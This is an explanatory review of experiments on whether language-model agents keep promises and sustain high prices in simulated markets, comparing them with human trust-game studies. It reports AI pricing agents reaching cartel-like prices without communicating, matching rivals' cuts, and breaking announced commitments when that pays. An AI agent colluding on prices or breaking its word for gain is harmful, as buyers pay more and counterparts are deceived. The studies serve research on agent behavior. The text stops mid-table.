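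A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose A and B agree that a seller charging $2.00 while the other charges $2.50 must pay the other $60. Charging $2.50 is then best whatever the other seller does. If the other charges $2.50, charging $2.00 now earns $190 instead of $250, less than the $225 from charging $2.50. If the other charges $2.00, charging $2.50 earns $210, more than the $200 from charging $2.00.

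A mediator is a third party that sets prices for sellers that delegate the decision to it, following a plan everyone can read beforehand. It could set a price of $2.50 if both sellers delegate and $2.00 if only one does. Neither seller then risks being the only one to charge the high price.

Both devices work only if someone can collect the payment or carry out the plan, so they suit lawful promises, such as meeting a delivery date, better than a cartel's price floor.

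### What the view predicts for language-model agents

If unenforced promises are empty, agents should keep a promise when they have nothing to gain by breaking it and break the same promise when the payoffs make that worthwhile, however solemnly they worded it. Markets with and without messages should end up with the same prices, unless the sellers' interests are close enough for messages to help them coordinate. A difference in prices would not by itself disprove the view, because a language model may respond to the mere presence of extra text. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the effect of a message's strategic content and the effect of generic text as separate hypotheses.

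If the view is right, agents should also break promises in repeated games, especially when they know which round is last. They should do so less often only when something changes the payoffs, such as a fine, a contract or the removal of the end date. A drop in breaches without such a change would count against the view. In the ten-round public goods game in *When Agents Lie*, the GPT-5.2 agents' breach rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, but agents can also lower their breach rate by openly announcing that they will contribute little.

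## The view that it depends on the model's training and its instructions

The arguments about repetition and about empty promises both assume a seller that cares only about its own profit, which may not describe a language model. A model first learns to predict human text, in which people both keep and break promises. Its developer then trains it to be honest and helpful and to succeed at the tasks users give it. When keeping a promise would reduce profit, the training for honesty favors keeping it, while the training for task success may favor breaking it. On this view, whether an agent keeps its promise depends on which training has more influence in that situation, and so on the model and the wording of its instructions.

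### People who keep promises at a cost

People often keep promises that nobody can enforce, even when it costs them money. In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), pairs of students in California played a game once. If player A stayed out, both got $5. If A went in, player B could take $14 and leave A nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. Rolling cost B $4 and gave A $10 on average. If A went in and got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had chosen not to roll or had rolled a 1.

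A selfish B never rolls, and an A who expects this stays out. Without notes, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 67% rolled, and the share of pairs in which A went in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, notes from B raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

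Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. That gap overstates the effect of promising, because Bs who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise. But the chance to write a note also raised the overall share of Bs who rolled, which this self-selection can't explain.

The subjects may also have wanted to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure, meant to rule out concern about onlookers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

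In Charness's earlier experiment with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, few of the people who announced cooperation kept their word. People may keep their promises less often in a prisoner's dilemma than in the trust game because they fear that the other player will defect. In the trust game, B's choice counts only if A has already trusted B, so B doesn't have this fear. Even among people, then, promises seem to affect behavior more in some situations than in others.

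### Guilt or a preference for keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel bad about giving others less than those others expected. Let τ be the probability of rolling that B thinks A has in mind. B then believes that A expects 10τ dollars on average. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, and B suffers guilt worth γ × 10τ, where γ measures how sensitive B is. B rolls when

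14 − 10γτ < 10, which is the same as γτ > 0.4.

If γ is 0.6, B rolls only when B thinks A puts the chance that B will roll above two-thirds. A promise can raise τ and so make not rolling more painful.

The experimenters paid players for accurate guesses about each other. In the $5 version with notes from B, the Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As expected 73% of Bs to roll, while those who didn't roll guessed 45%. This fits guilt aversion, but people who intend to roll for some other reason may also assume that others expect them to.

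Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectations it creates. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs before they knew which of them would choose. A computer then picked one student in each pair to choose between the same two options, now in euros. In half of the pairs, it also replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. Only the chooser knew about the swap, and the chooser could read the new partner's earlier chat. A partner who had received a promise would therefore expect just as much with or without a swap.

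Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had promised, and 54% of the time for a stranger who had received the same promise from someone else. Their guesses about what the partner expected did not differ significantly between the two cases, so if guilt about expectations explained promise-keeping, they should have treated both partners alike. Choosers also rolled about as often for strangers who had received a promise as for strangers who hadn't (54% against 52%), although they guessed that those who had received one expected more.

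Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping their own word. His data also suggest that promisers aren't simply nicer people. When choosers faced a stranger who had received a promise, those who had made a promise themselves and those who hadn't both rolled 54% of the time. But choosers still broke 27% of the promises they could have kept to the original partner. More than half of them also rolled for people they had promised nothing, so the promise raised the rate of rolling by about 19 percentage points.

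### The same game with different models

Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless by having people judge their answers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) point out that these methods were developed for assistants that serve one user and may not teach a model how to weigh payoffs when playing against a rival.

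In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The players met once and sent no messages. As second player, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after the first player cooperated, compared with 31% for people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models built for science and coding, cooperated 1% of the time with the same prompts.

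The payoffs and wording were the same, so the difference must come from the models, but it may reflect how much they could reason before answering rather than their values. Lu and colleagues limited answers to 20 characters, which left GPT-4o no room to work through the payoffs, whereas o3-mini and o4-mini reason before they answer. All three models are well behind current ones.

GPT-4o hardly responded to the size of the temptation. In the version where defecting earned the most, a second player whose partner had cooperated could earn 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time whether the experimenters said a point was worth 50 cents or $5,000, though it received no real money in either case.

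Wording had a much larger effect. Lu and colleagues had rewritten the instructions from the human experiment to suit a language model. With their version, GPT-4o cooperated 2% of the time after the first player defected. With the original instructions and the same payoffs, it cooperated 95% of the time. This difference is crucial for an agreement that depends on punishing defection.

Telling the model what to care about was less effective. When Lu and colleagues described the agent as purely self-interested, it still always cooperated with a partner that had cooperated. It cooperated less when it moved first (66% instead of 97%). But it cooperated more after its partner defected (34% instead of 2%), which is the opposite of what a self-interested player would do. So instructions can greatly change an agent's behavior, but not in the intended direction.

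### Training sellers to have different preferences

Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. They made a self-interested version and a moral version, using 400 examples for each. Every example described a prisoner's dilemma with its own payoffs, then gave worked reasoning and the best answer according to a formula.

For the self-interested version, the best answer was the one that gave the player the highest expected payoff. For the moral version, the formula gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if the other player adopted the same strategy. The second part is a simple form of Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. The examples assumed that the other player would cooperate as often as people had in the earlier experiment.

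Afterwards, the self-interested version always defected when it moved second. It always cooperated when it moved first, even though its own stated guesses about the other player made cooperating first a mistake. Lu and colleagues suspect they included too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer. The model seems to have learned a habit of cooperating first from the examples, as well as a way of calculating.

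The researchers then had two copies of the same version sell rival products in three runs of 300 rounds each. A unit cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.93. Charging the monopoly price would have raised the agents' combined profit per round from 44.6 to 67.5. The agents saw past prices and their own profits and kept notes for themselves, but they could not write to each other.

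Both prompts made the user's long-run profit the top priority. The one Lu and colleagues call collusive warned the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The one they call competitive encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options, and added that a seller that charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. The table gives the average prices over the last 20 rounds.

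| Both sellers run | Warning about profitability | Reminder that undercutting sells more |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Self-interested version | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Moral version | $1.64 | $1.44 |

Training and instructions both affected prices, but instructions had the larger effect. Changing the instructions lowered prices by 20 to 31 cents. Under the same instructions, the fine-tuned models' prices were never more than 20 cents below the original model's. The rival also mattered, since when a moral seller faced a self-interested one, their average prices ended up within three cents of each other under either set of instructions.

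The moral version charged less than the self-interested one under both sets of instructions, and with the reminder about undercutting it charged less than the competitive price. This is harder to explain. Half the weight in the moral formula is on what a seller would earn if both charged the same price, and that amount is highest at the monopoly price. Two sellers that followed the formula exactly would each charge about $1.71 in a single round, well above the competitive price.

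Lu and colleagues consider this low price consistent with Kantian preferences. It might be if the formula included the buyers, but it counts only the two players. The phrase "the right thing to do" in the training text may have led the model to associate its role with fair prices for customers. A developer who trains a model on one game can't assume that the model will apply the same preference when it sets prices.

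With only three runs per condition, small differences in the table mean little. The self-interested version's prices averaged $1.48, but individual prices were scattered widely around the competitive level. The experiment shows that training and wording can change what an agent does when payoffs stay the same. Because no agent promised anything, it doesn't show whether they also change how an agent keeps promises.

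### Competitive and neutral wording

*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) compared two wordings of the prompt in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Agents running Google's Gemini managed two firms, each able to make two products, and the price of each product depended on how much both firms made. Each firm saw past prices and quantities, but not the other's profit or strategy.

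The competitive wording instructed each agent to maximize profit by outperforming the other firm and to dominate the market, and it recommended aggressive tactics. The neutral wording instructed each agent to maximize profit through efficient decisions, with attention to balancing supply and demand. Each firm was making only one of the products after two rounds with the neutral wording, while firms given the competitive wording took five rounds to reach only a partial split.

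A split like this can be a form of cooperation. Suppose each product's price is $10 minus the total number of units the two firms make, and every unit costs $1. If each firm chooses its best quantities given the other's, both make 3 units of each product and each earns $18. If they divide the products, each makes 4.5 units of its own and earns $20.25. Either firm could then earn about $5 more by also making some of the other's product, so the split lasts only if neither does.

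Suppose instead that each firm can make one product for $1 a unit and the other for $6. The costlier product sells for $5.50 when only the rival makes it, so the firm stays out of that market simply to avoid a loss. Jain and Kiran don't report the costs or the demand in their simulation, so it is unclear whether their agents cooperated or just made what was cheapest for them.

They also don't say which version of Gemini they used or how often they repeated each ten-round simulation. If they ran each simulation only once, the difference between two rounds and five could be due to chance. They changed the firm's role, its objective, its recommended tactics and the description of the market all at once, so the result can't show which phrase mattered. Their explanation, that "efficiency" makes dividing the market look like the obvious solution, is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't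 test it.

The result is in the same direction as that of Lu and colleagues, whose sellers also coordinated less under the more competitive instructions. This agreement is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but the result is too little evidence to predict how a current model would respond to either wording. It also provides no evidence about promises, because the two firms never exchanged any.

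### What would count against the view

The view can be made precise enough to answer the objection that "it depends" fits any result. Suppose a seller agent acts as if breaking its word costs it c dollars. In the last week of the two-price market, it gains $25 by cutting its price if its rival keeps to $2.50. The agent cuts its price if c is zero, as it would if unenforced promises were empty, but keeps its promise if c is $30.

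On this view, c differs between models and changes with the instructions. The view yields predictions only if c stays roughly the same across games for a given model and set of instructions. An experimenter could then estimate c in one game and use it to predict breaches in another.

Payoffs still matter, since an agent with a c of $30 would break a promise to gain $100. A model whose breach rate depended only on the payoffs, across different instructions and games, would count against the view. A single model like that could be an exception, but if most current models behaved that way, the view would be wrong in practice. It would also fail if breach rates varied as much between identical runs as between models or wordings, because knowing the model and its instructions would then not help a user predict breaches.

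Some results already suggest that models act on payoffs alone. Besides o3-mini and o4-mini, all the recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in one-round games. Models may converge on that behavior if developers put more and more weight on task success, but they don't seem to have converged yet. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 often still cooperated in the last round, unlike Gemini 3 Pro. But neither had promised to cooperate, so the difference may reflect a general willingness to cooperate rather than a tendency to keep commitments.

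Vanberg's partner swap could separate a preference for keeping one's word from guilt aversion. An experimenter could show one copy of a model a message history in which it promised to charge $2.50 in the last round, and show another copy a history in which a different agent, since replaced, made that promise to the same rival. The payoffs and the rival's expectations would be identical, so a pure profit maximizer would cut its price equally often after either history. An agent that cut less often after its own promise would be acting as if it preferred to keep its word. If it honored both promises equally, and did so more often when the rival wrote that it was counting on the price, guilt aversion would describe its behavior better. The experimenter could then repeat the test with instructions that mention only profit and with instructions that also ask for honest dealing, to measure how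 much the result depends on the wording.

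## How agents answer a rival's price cut

Retaliation can sustain a price agreement only if sellers actually retaliate when a rival cuts its price. Experimenters can test this without an agreement by having agents set prices without communicating and recording how the others respond when one makes a cut. Some responses are to match the cut, undercut it or punish the rival, but many language-model sellers do not react.

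### The standard market

Most of these experiments use a simulated market that Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used in 2020 to test simpler pricing algorithms. In this market, a few firms sell similar products that cost $1 a unit to make, and they all set their prices at the same time each period. Lu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned sellers in the same market.

Demand follows a logit formula, in which a cheaper product attracts more buyers but never all of them. A product with price p gets a score of e^((2 − p)/0.25), and buying nothing gets a score of 1. Each product's share of the buyers is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If two firms both charge the monopoly price of $1.93, each product scores 1.32. Each firm then sells to 1.32/(1.32 + 1.32 + 1), or 36%, of the buyers, and 27% buy nothing. With 100 buyers, each firm earns about $33.75 a period, compared with about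 $22.30 at the competitive price of $1.47.

Researchers usually measure profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. Two firms that earn $28 each are at 50%. Very high prices can also produce a low figure. If both firms charge $3.00, almost no one buys, each firm earns less than $4, and the figure is far below 0%.

Matching is a stronger punishment in this market than in the vending example, at least for large cuts. Suppose both firms charge $1.93 and one cuts to $1.74. The firm that cuts earns $40.63 that period, a gain of about $6.90. If its rival then matches and both stay at $1.74, each earns $31.44 a period, and the lower profit cancels the gain after about three periods. Small cuts are still tempting. A cut to $1.89 gains $1.91 and costs only about 9 cents a period once the rival matches, so the gain takes 22 periods to cancel.

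### Two sellers running GPT-4

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, with GPT-4 as both sellers. Each prompt showed the last 100 periods and the notes the agent had written for itself in the previous period. They did 21 runs with each of two instructions, which Lu and colleagues also used. One warned the sellers not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that undercutting usually sells more.

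With the reminder, GPT-4's prices over the last 50 periods averaged $1.69 and its profits reached about 55% on the scale. With the warning, its prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and its profits came close to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2, a much later model released in December 2025 and since followed by newer ones, averaged $1.79 in 21 runs with the warning, and its profits reached 43%. Its median price was $1.72, so a few runs with very high prices may have raised the average price while reducing the average profit.

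When one GPT-4 seller had the warning and its rival had the reminder, the warned seller charged less than it did against another warned seller, so it adjusted to its rival. It still charged more than the rival and earned less.

Fish and colleagues also tested impatience by changing the instruction that contained the reminder so that it told sellers to prefer early profit to late profit. The average price in 12 runs was $1.685, almost the same as the $1.689 without the change. The sellers' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often with the change, perhaps because even an instruction to care less about the future draws attention to it. These results are hard to reconcile with sellers that weigh today's gain from a price cut against later losses.

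To measure retaliation, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period:

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

With the warning, a was 0.484 and b was 0.103, so if the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the seller's next price was about 1 cent lower. The estimates imply that this response would grow to about 2 cents if the rival kept its price there. With the reminder, b was only 0.022, and the response to the same 10-cent cut would never exceed a third of a cent.

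Fish and colleagues base their account of retaliation on these positive values of b. But a seller that cares only about the current period also lowers its price when its rival does, to win back buyers. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), such a seller would answer a 10-cent cut in this market with a cut of about 3 to 4 cents. GPT-4's average response was smaller, though the average could still hide a few harsh responses among many periods in which nothing happened.

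Tran and Yu also found a positive b for sellers that had no reason to punish. They told sellers running gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, that only the current period counted. They estimated b at 0.21, twice the estimate for GPT-4.

The other evidence comes from the sellers' written plans, which Fish and colleagues split into 88,419 sentences. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war. A program that compares meanings placed 221 of them closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of those came from sellers with the warning. In the reset runs mentioned earlier, replacing an agent's notes with one of these sentences raised prices by about 4 cents on average, or 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

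The researchers erased the agent's other notes in both versions of the test, which might itself have changed its price. But prices moved in opposite directions in the two versions, so the content of the plan mattered. An agent that writes about avoiding price wars sets slightly higher prices, but this doesn't show that its rival would start a price war.

### Four sellers, four developers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the market and varied which models ran them. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its developer offered, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The instructions were a shortened version of the earlier ones, with the warning removed. They set long-run profit as the goal and stated that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. Each agent saw the last 20 periods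 and its own short notes, and none could send messages.

With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price raises its own profit by about 70% and reduces each rival's by more than half.

Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if at most five of those periods included a price change of more than half a cent.

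| Sellers | Average price | Profit (0 = competitive, 100% = monopoly) | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | $2.06 | 35% | 1 |
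| Two Claude, two GPT | $1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | $1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned none of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, but they weren't competing hard. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, where most buyers stay away. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at $3.00, every Gemini seller's opening price. Those sellers earned less than half of the competitive profit, yet in their notes they described the situation as stable cooperation.

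In the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini both cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After that, Gemini answered only 22% of new undercuts with a cut in the next period, and Claude only 18%, so a rival could usually undercut either of them and keep the extra sales.

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged $1.79. Charging six cents less was enough for DeepSeek to earn 87% on the profit scale, against 59% for Gemini. Gemini had opened with the highest price and kept prices up across the market, but its rivals collected more of the profit. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order when all four models compete, but in the figures for that market, Claude is slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

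Lee also reports how often sellers matched a rival that had just undercut them, which Lee defines as ending up within two cents of the rival's price. In the later periods, Gemini matched 48% of undercuts and GPT matched 68%. These figures overstate how often sellers responded. Gemini lowered its price after only 22% of undercuts, so at least 26% of undercuts counted as matched without any cut by Gemini. This can happen when the rival's price is only a cent or two lower, or when the rival raises its price again.

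High prices in these markets therefore seem to persist more because agents rarely change their prices than because they fear retaliation. After period 30, Gemini changed its price in 8% of periods and Claude in 3%. The agents' notes also provide little evidence that worry about price wars keeps prices up. DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of cases and Claude's in 4%, yet Claude's markets were far more profitable.

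Many of the undercuts Lee counted may have been tiny, and the same sellers might have responded to a large cut more forcefully. The results also come from one prompt and four cheap models that hardly reasoned before answering. Larger models from the same developers may behave differently.

Profits averaged 31% across all the markets with mixed models and 40% in markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high and that differences between agents generally weakened this effect. Differences in model size were an exception. The larger model could keep the price high while the smaller one followed, which resembles Gemini's role in Lee's markets.

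### Markets that became competitive

The consultancy Keystone got a different result with nearly the same market. In *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues used the same demand formula and the instruction with the warning, but ran each market for 3,000 periods instead of 300. They did eight runs with two GPT-4o sellers and eight with two o3-mini sellers. Prices fell towards the competitive level in both groups. The o3-mini sellers reached that level after 500 to 700 periods. The GPT-4o sellers took longer, and in some runs they hadn't reached it by the end.

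Bagaria and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models and longer runs, and suggest that smarter models reach competitive prices faster. The length of the runs is the better explanation, because GPT-5.2 is newer than either of their models and still charged high prices in the runs by Fish and colleagues. Lu and colleagues got an average price of $1.84 from GPT-4o with the same warning, measured at the end of 300 rounds. If Keystone had stopped its o3-mini markets at 300 periods, prices there would not have reached the competitive level either.

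GPT-4o's prices are also hard to interpret because the model often failed to find the most profitable price even without a rival. When Bagaria and colleagues tested it as the only seller in a market, it found that price in only a third of the runs, while o3-mini always found it. GPT-4o may therefore have charged too much or too little against a rival for reasons unrelated to competition.

Run length can't explain every disagreement. Tran and Yu also ran GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' prompts, for 100 to 150 periods. Only two of eight markets reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was 14% above the competitive level, too small a difference to rule out chance. In Fish and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 sellers earned 22% above the competitive level. These two figures are much closer than the labels "cartel-like" and "competitive" suggest, and eight markets are too few to tell them apart.

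Small choices in how a firm sets up its agent may matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices depend on how the prompt presents past prices, on the agent's written memory, on whether it can see its rivals' prices, and on who the rivals are. In the setup used by Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the raw history of its rival's prices and replies with a single number. Agents in this setup kept prices high even when the cheapest seller won every buyer, so high prices don't require product differences.

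### One defection in ten rounds

Earlier research used the prisoner's dilemma to observe how language models retaliate. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models, all now long out of date, play ten rounds against each other and against simple programs. Each player scored 8 points when both cooperated and 5 when both defected. If only one defected, it scored 10 and the other scored nothing.

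One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. When playing it, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected for the rest of the game, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 defected only once. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Meta's Llama 2 never defected, even against a program that always defected. Claude 2, by contrast, defected in 90% of rounds against a program that always cooperated.

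GPT-4's behavior looks like harsh punishment, but it was also profitable because the program never retaliated. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting nine times and would have earned 72 by forgiving the program at once. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. At least in that version, GPT-4 was probably taking advantage of an opponent that would not retaliate. It started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, so the wording of the prompt affected whether it forgave.

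In a good test of retaliation, punishing a rival would lower the agent's own payoff in the short run. The game's fixed length is also a problem, because GPT-4 was told there would be ten rounds, and by backward induction the best strategy is to defect in all of them.

### How to test for punishment

An experimenter can test whether sellers punish price cuts by forcing one seller to cut and comparing the result with an identical market in which nobody cut. To count as punishment, the rival's response must be larger than that of a seller that cares only about the current period, and it must leave the seller that cut with less profit than if it had not cut. A different cut might still have been profitable, so the experimenter also has to look for the most profitable way of departing from the high price.

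Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. Each seller keeps a table with one row for every pair of prices the two sellers could have charged last period, and one column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit that will follow from choosing that price in that situation. After every period, the seller updates the estimate for the price it just charged, using the profit it earned and the highest estimate in the row for the prices both sellers just charged. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random, less and less often as training goes on.

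Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of these sellers and then switched off the learning. Prices had settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They first repeated Calvano's test, forcing one seller to charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. The rival's price fell in nearly every pair, and then both prices almost always recovered. The first seller lost money by cutting its price in 92% of pairs, which seems to show that punishment worked.

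The researchers then used dynamic programming to find the best possible deviation. Once learning is off, the rival's table fixes its reply to every pair of prices, so they could calculate which price would bring the highest discounted profit over all later periods in each of the 225 situations. A seller that followed the best plan earned 17.5% more on average than it did by continuing as before, and only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain.

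The one-period test misses these gains because it assumes the seller returns to its usual pricing immediately after the cut. A seller that plans ahead can instead keep deviating or choose its later prices to suit the rival's response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the sellers never tried the profitable deviations.

Other checks make it doubtful that the rival was punishing cheating. When the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival responded with a price drop similar to the one that followed a price cut. When they paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The sellers had learned to keep prices high with one particular partner and had not learned a general rule for dealing with price cutters.

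These findings may not apply to all pricing algorithms. Training five pairs until they met Calvano's stricter stopping rule reduced the gain from the best plan to 10.4%. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that Q-learning can produce sellers that keep prices high even against an opponent that plays its most profitable response. In Frick's simulations, the algorithms answered a forced cut with one period of low prices, then raised prices back up, each matching the other's increases. Frick also measured the profit from one-period cuts, so a longer plan might have been profitable there too.

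### Forced cuts with language models

Tran and Yu ran the forced-cut test on language-model sellers. They copied a running market, including every agent's history and notes, and made one seller in the copy cut its price by 10% for one period. Both markets then continued with the same random settings, as far as the model's provider allowed. With OpenAI's models, two copies gave the same answer less than half the time even without a forced cut, which made the results noisier.

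With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 lowered its price by $1.01 for every dollar of its rival's cut, compared with 37 cents for a seller maximizing only current profit. It did not match the cut when told that only the current period counted. This supports the view that it was taking later rounds into account, though the comparison at cartel-like prices came from a single market.

It is less clear whether this response would deter a cut, because the deviating seller's profits varied so much that Tran and Yu couldn't tell whether it gained or lost. They classify GPT-5.2 as punishing because of the size of its response. It was the only one of nine pricing agents without special training that they classified this way. The others mostly ignored the cut or lowered their prices no further than current profit would justify.

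The agents' written responses did not reliably predict whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Several open models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, but none retaliated. The longer version of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* reports that most of its language-model strategies resembled a grim trigger, the permanent punishment in Friedman's theory. But at least one of them could return to high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly trying a high price, if its rival would follow. Luo and colleagues, however, found no evidence of credible threats among the pairs of sellers they trained.

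Training can produce a seller that matches price cuts or one that only appears likely to match them. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, against different scripted rivals. One rival copied the agent's last price, so the agent learned to keep its price high. Another repeatedly undercut the agent, which learned to match its cuts. When they paired each agent with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned almost the same profits.

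When one seller was forced to cut its price by 10%, agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, and the deviating seller earned an extra 39% of one period's competitive profit. In the first training run against the undercutting rival, the agents matched the cut in full, and the deviating seller lost 18%. Before the cut, an observer could not have distinguished these pairs by their prices alone.

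However, the punishment did not reliably make price cuts unprofitable. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs in which a 10% cut lost money. In re-runs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other seller matched them. None of the agents learned on its own to answer with a price war, which would have made the scripted rival stop undercutting. They almost never tried one during training, so they had little chance to discover that it was profitable.

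No language-model seller in these studies has passed the stricter test, in which even the best deviation loses money. The trained Qwen pairs fail it because small price cuts are profitable. Nobody has calculated the best deviation against GPT-5.2, but matching cuts exactly would probably not be enough to pass. Suppose GPT-5.2 matches every cut in a two-seller market that starts at the monopoly price. With Tran and Yu's discount factor of 0.95, a rival that cuts from $1.93 to $1.89 and stays there gains $1.91 at once. The present value of its later losses is only about $1.64, so the cut is profitable.

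Dynamic programming can't be applied directly to a language model, because the model's state is pages of price history and notes instead of one of 225 rows in a table. Experimenters could still copy the market many times and try a different plan in each copy, such as a small permanent cut, a large cut followed by a slow return, or a cut every tenth period. A rival could gain at least as much by deviating as the best of these plans does. If any plan raises the rival's profit, the seller's punishment isn't strong enough to deter a rival that finds that plan. If none does, a profitable plan could still exist, but the seller would have withstood far more than a single forced cut.

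## Whether agents do what they announce when breaking pays

The sellers in these pricing experiments made no promises to each other. Testing whether agents keep promises requires agents that have announced one action but would earn more by choosing another. Shi and colleagues ran two such tests in 2026, one with a single round and one with ten.

### One round with an assigned announcement

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by Shi and colleagues, ran a single-round test on nine models from six developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers gave each model the rules of a game, the other players' public announcements and an announcement presented as the model's own, which it had not written. They then asked what it would actually do. They covered every possible combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players, asking each question five times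 and counting the most common answer.

Three of the six games offer two choices. They are the Diner's Dilemma, the El Farol game (going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go) and the Volunteer's Dilemma (everyone suffers unless somebody accepts a small loss). In the other three, each player picks a number from 0 to 5. The number is how many fish to catch from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a shared pool, or how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on whoever works least.

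In the lake game, breaking a commitment can benefit every player. Suppose three players share the lake. Each keeps its catch unless the total exceeds 9 fish, in which case the lake collapses and all three get nothing. The model is told that it announced 2 fish and that the other two announced 4 each. If all three do as they announced, the total is 10 and nobody gets anything. If the model catches 1 fish instead and the others catch 4 each, the total is 9 and all three keep their catch.

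Shi and colleagues sort breaches into four kinds by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that the other players do what they announced:

- A win-win breach earns the agent more and leaves the group no worse off, like catching 1 fish in the example.
- A selfish breach earns the agent more and leaves the group worse off, like holding back tokens that it had announced for the shared pool.
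- An altruistic breach helps the group but earns the agent nothing extra, like catching no fish in the example.
- A sabotaging breach helps neither. A model that had announced 1 fish and caught 2 would ruin the lake and lose its own catch.

The models' overall breach rate of 56.6% is only about ten percentage points below that of a hypothetical agent that ignores its own announcement and picks whatever earns the most if the others do as they announced. Such an agent would still do what it had announced by coincidence half the time in a game with two actions, and one time in six in a game with six. Its breach rate over the six games would be 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's.

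An agent choosing at random would also have a breach rate of 66.7%, so the overall rate can't show whether models break their announcements for profit. The shared-pool game gives a clearer answer. Each player starts with 5 tokens, and the game multiplies the tokens in the pool by 1.5 and divides them equally. With five players, a contributed token returns 0.3 to its contributor, so a player gains 0.7 for every token it holds back, whatever the others do. Breaking an announcement pays whenever the announcement is above zero, which is five times in six (83%).

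| Model | Announcements broken, all six games | Announcements broken, shared pool with five players |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% |
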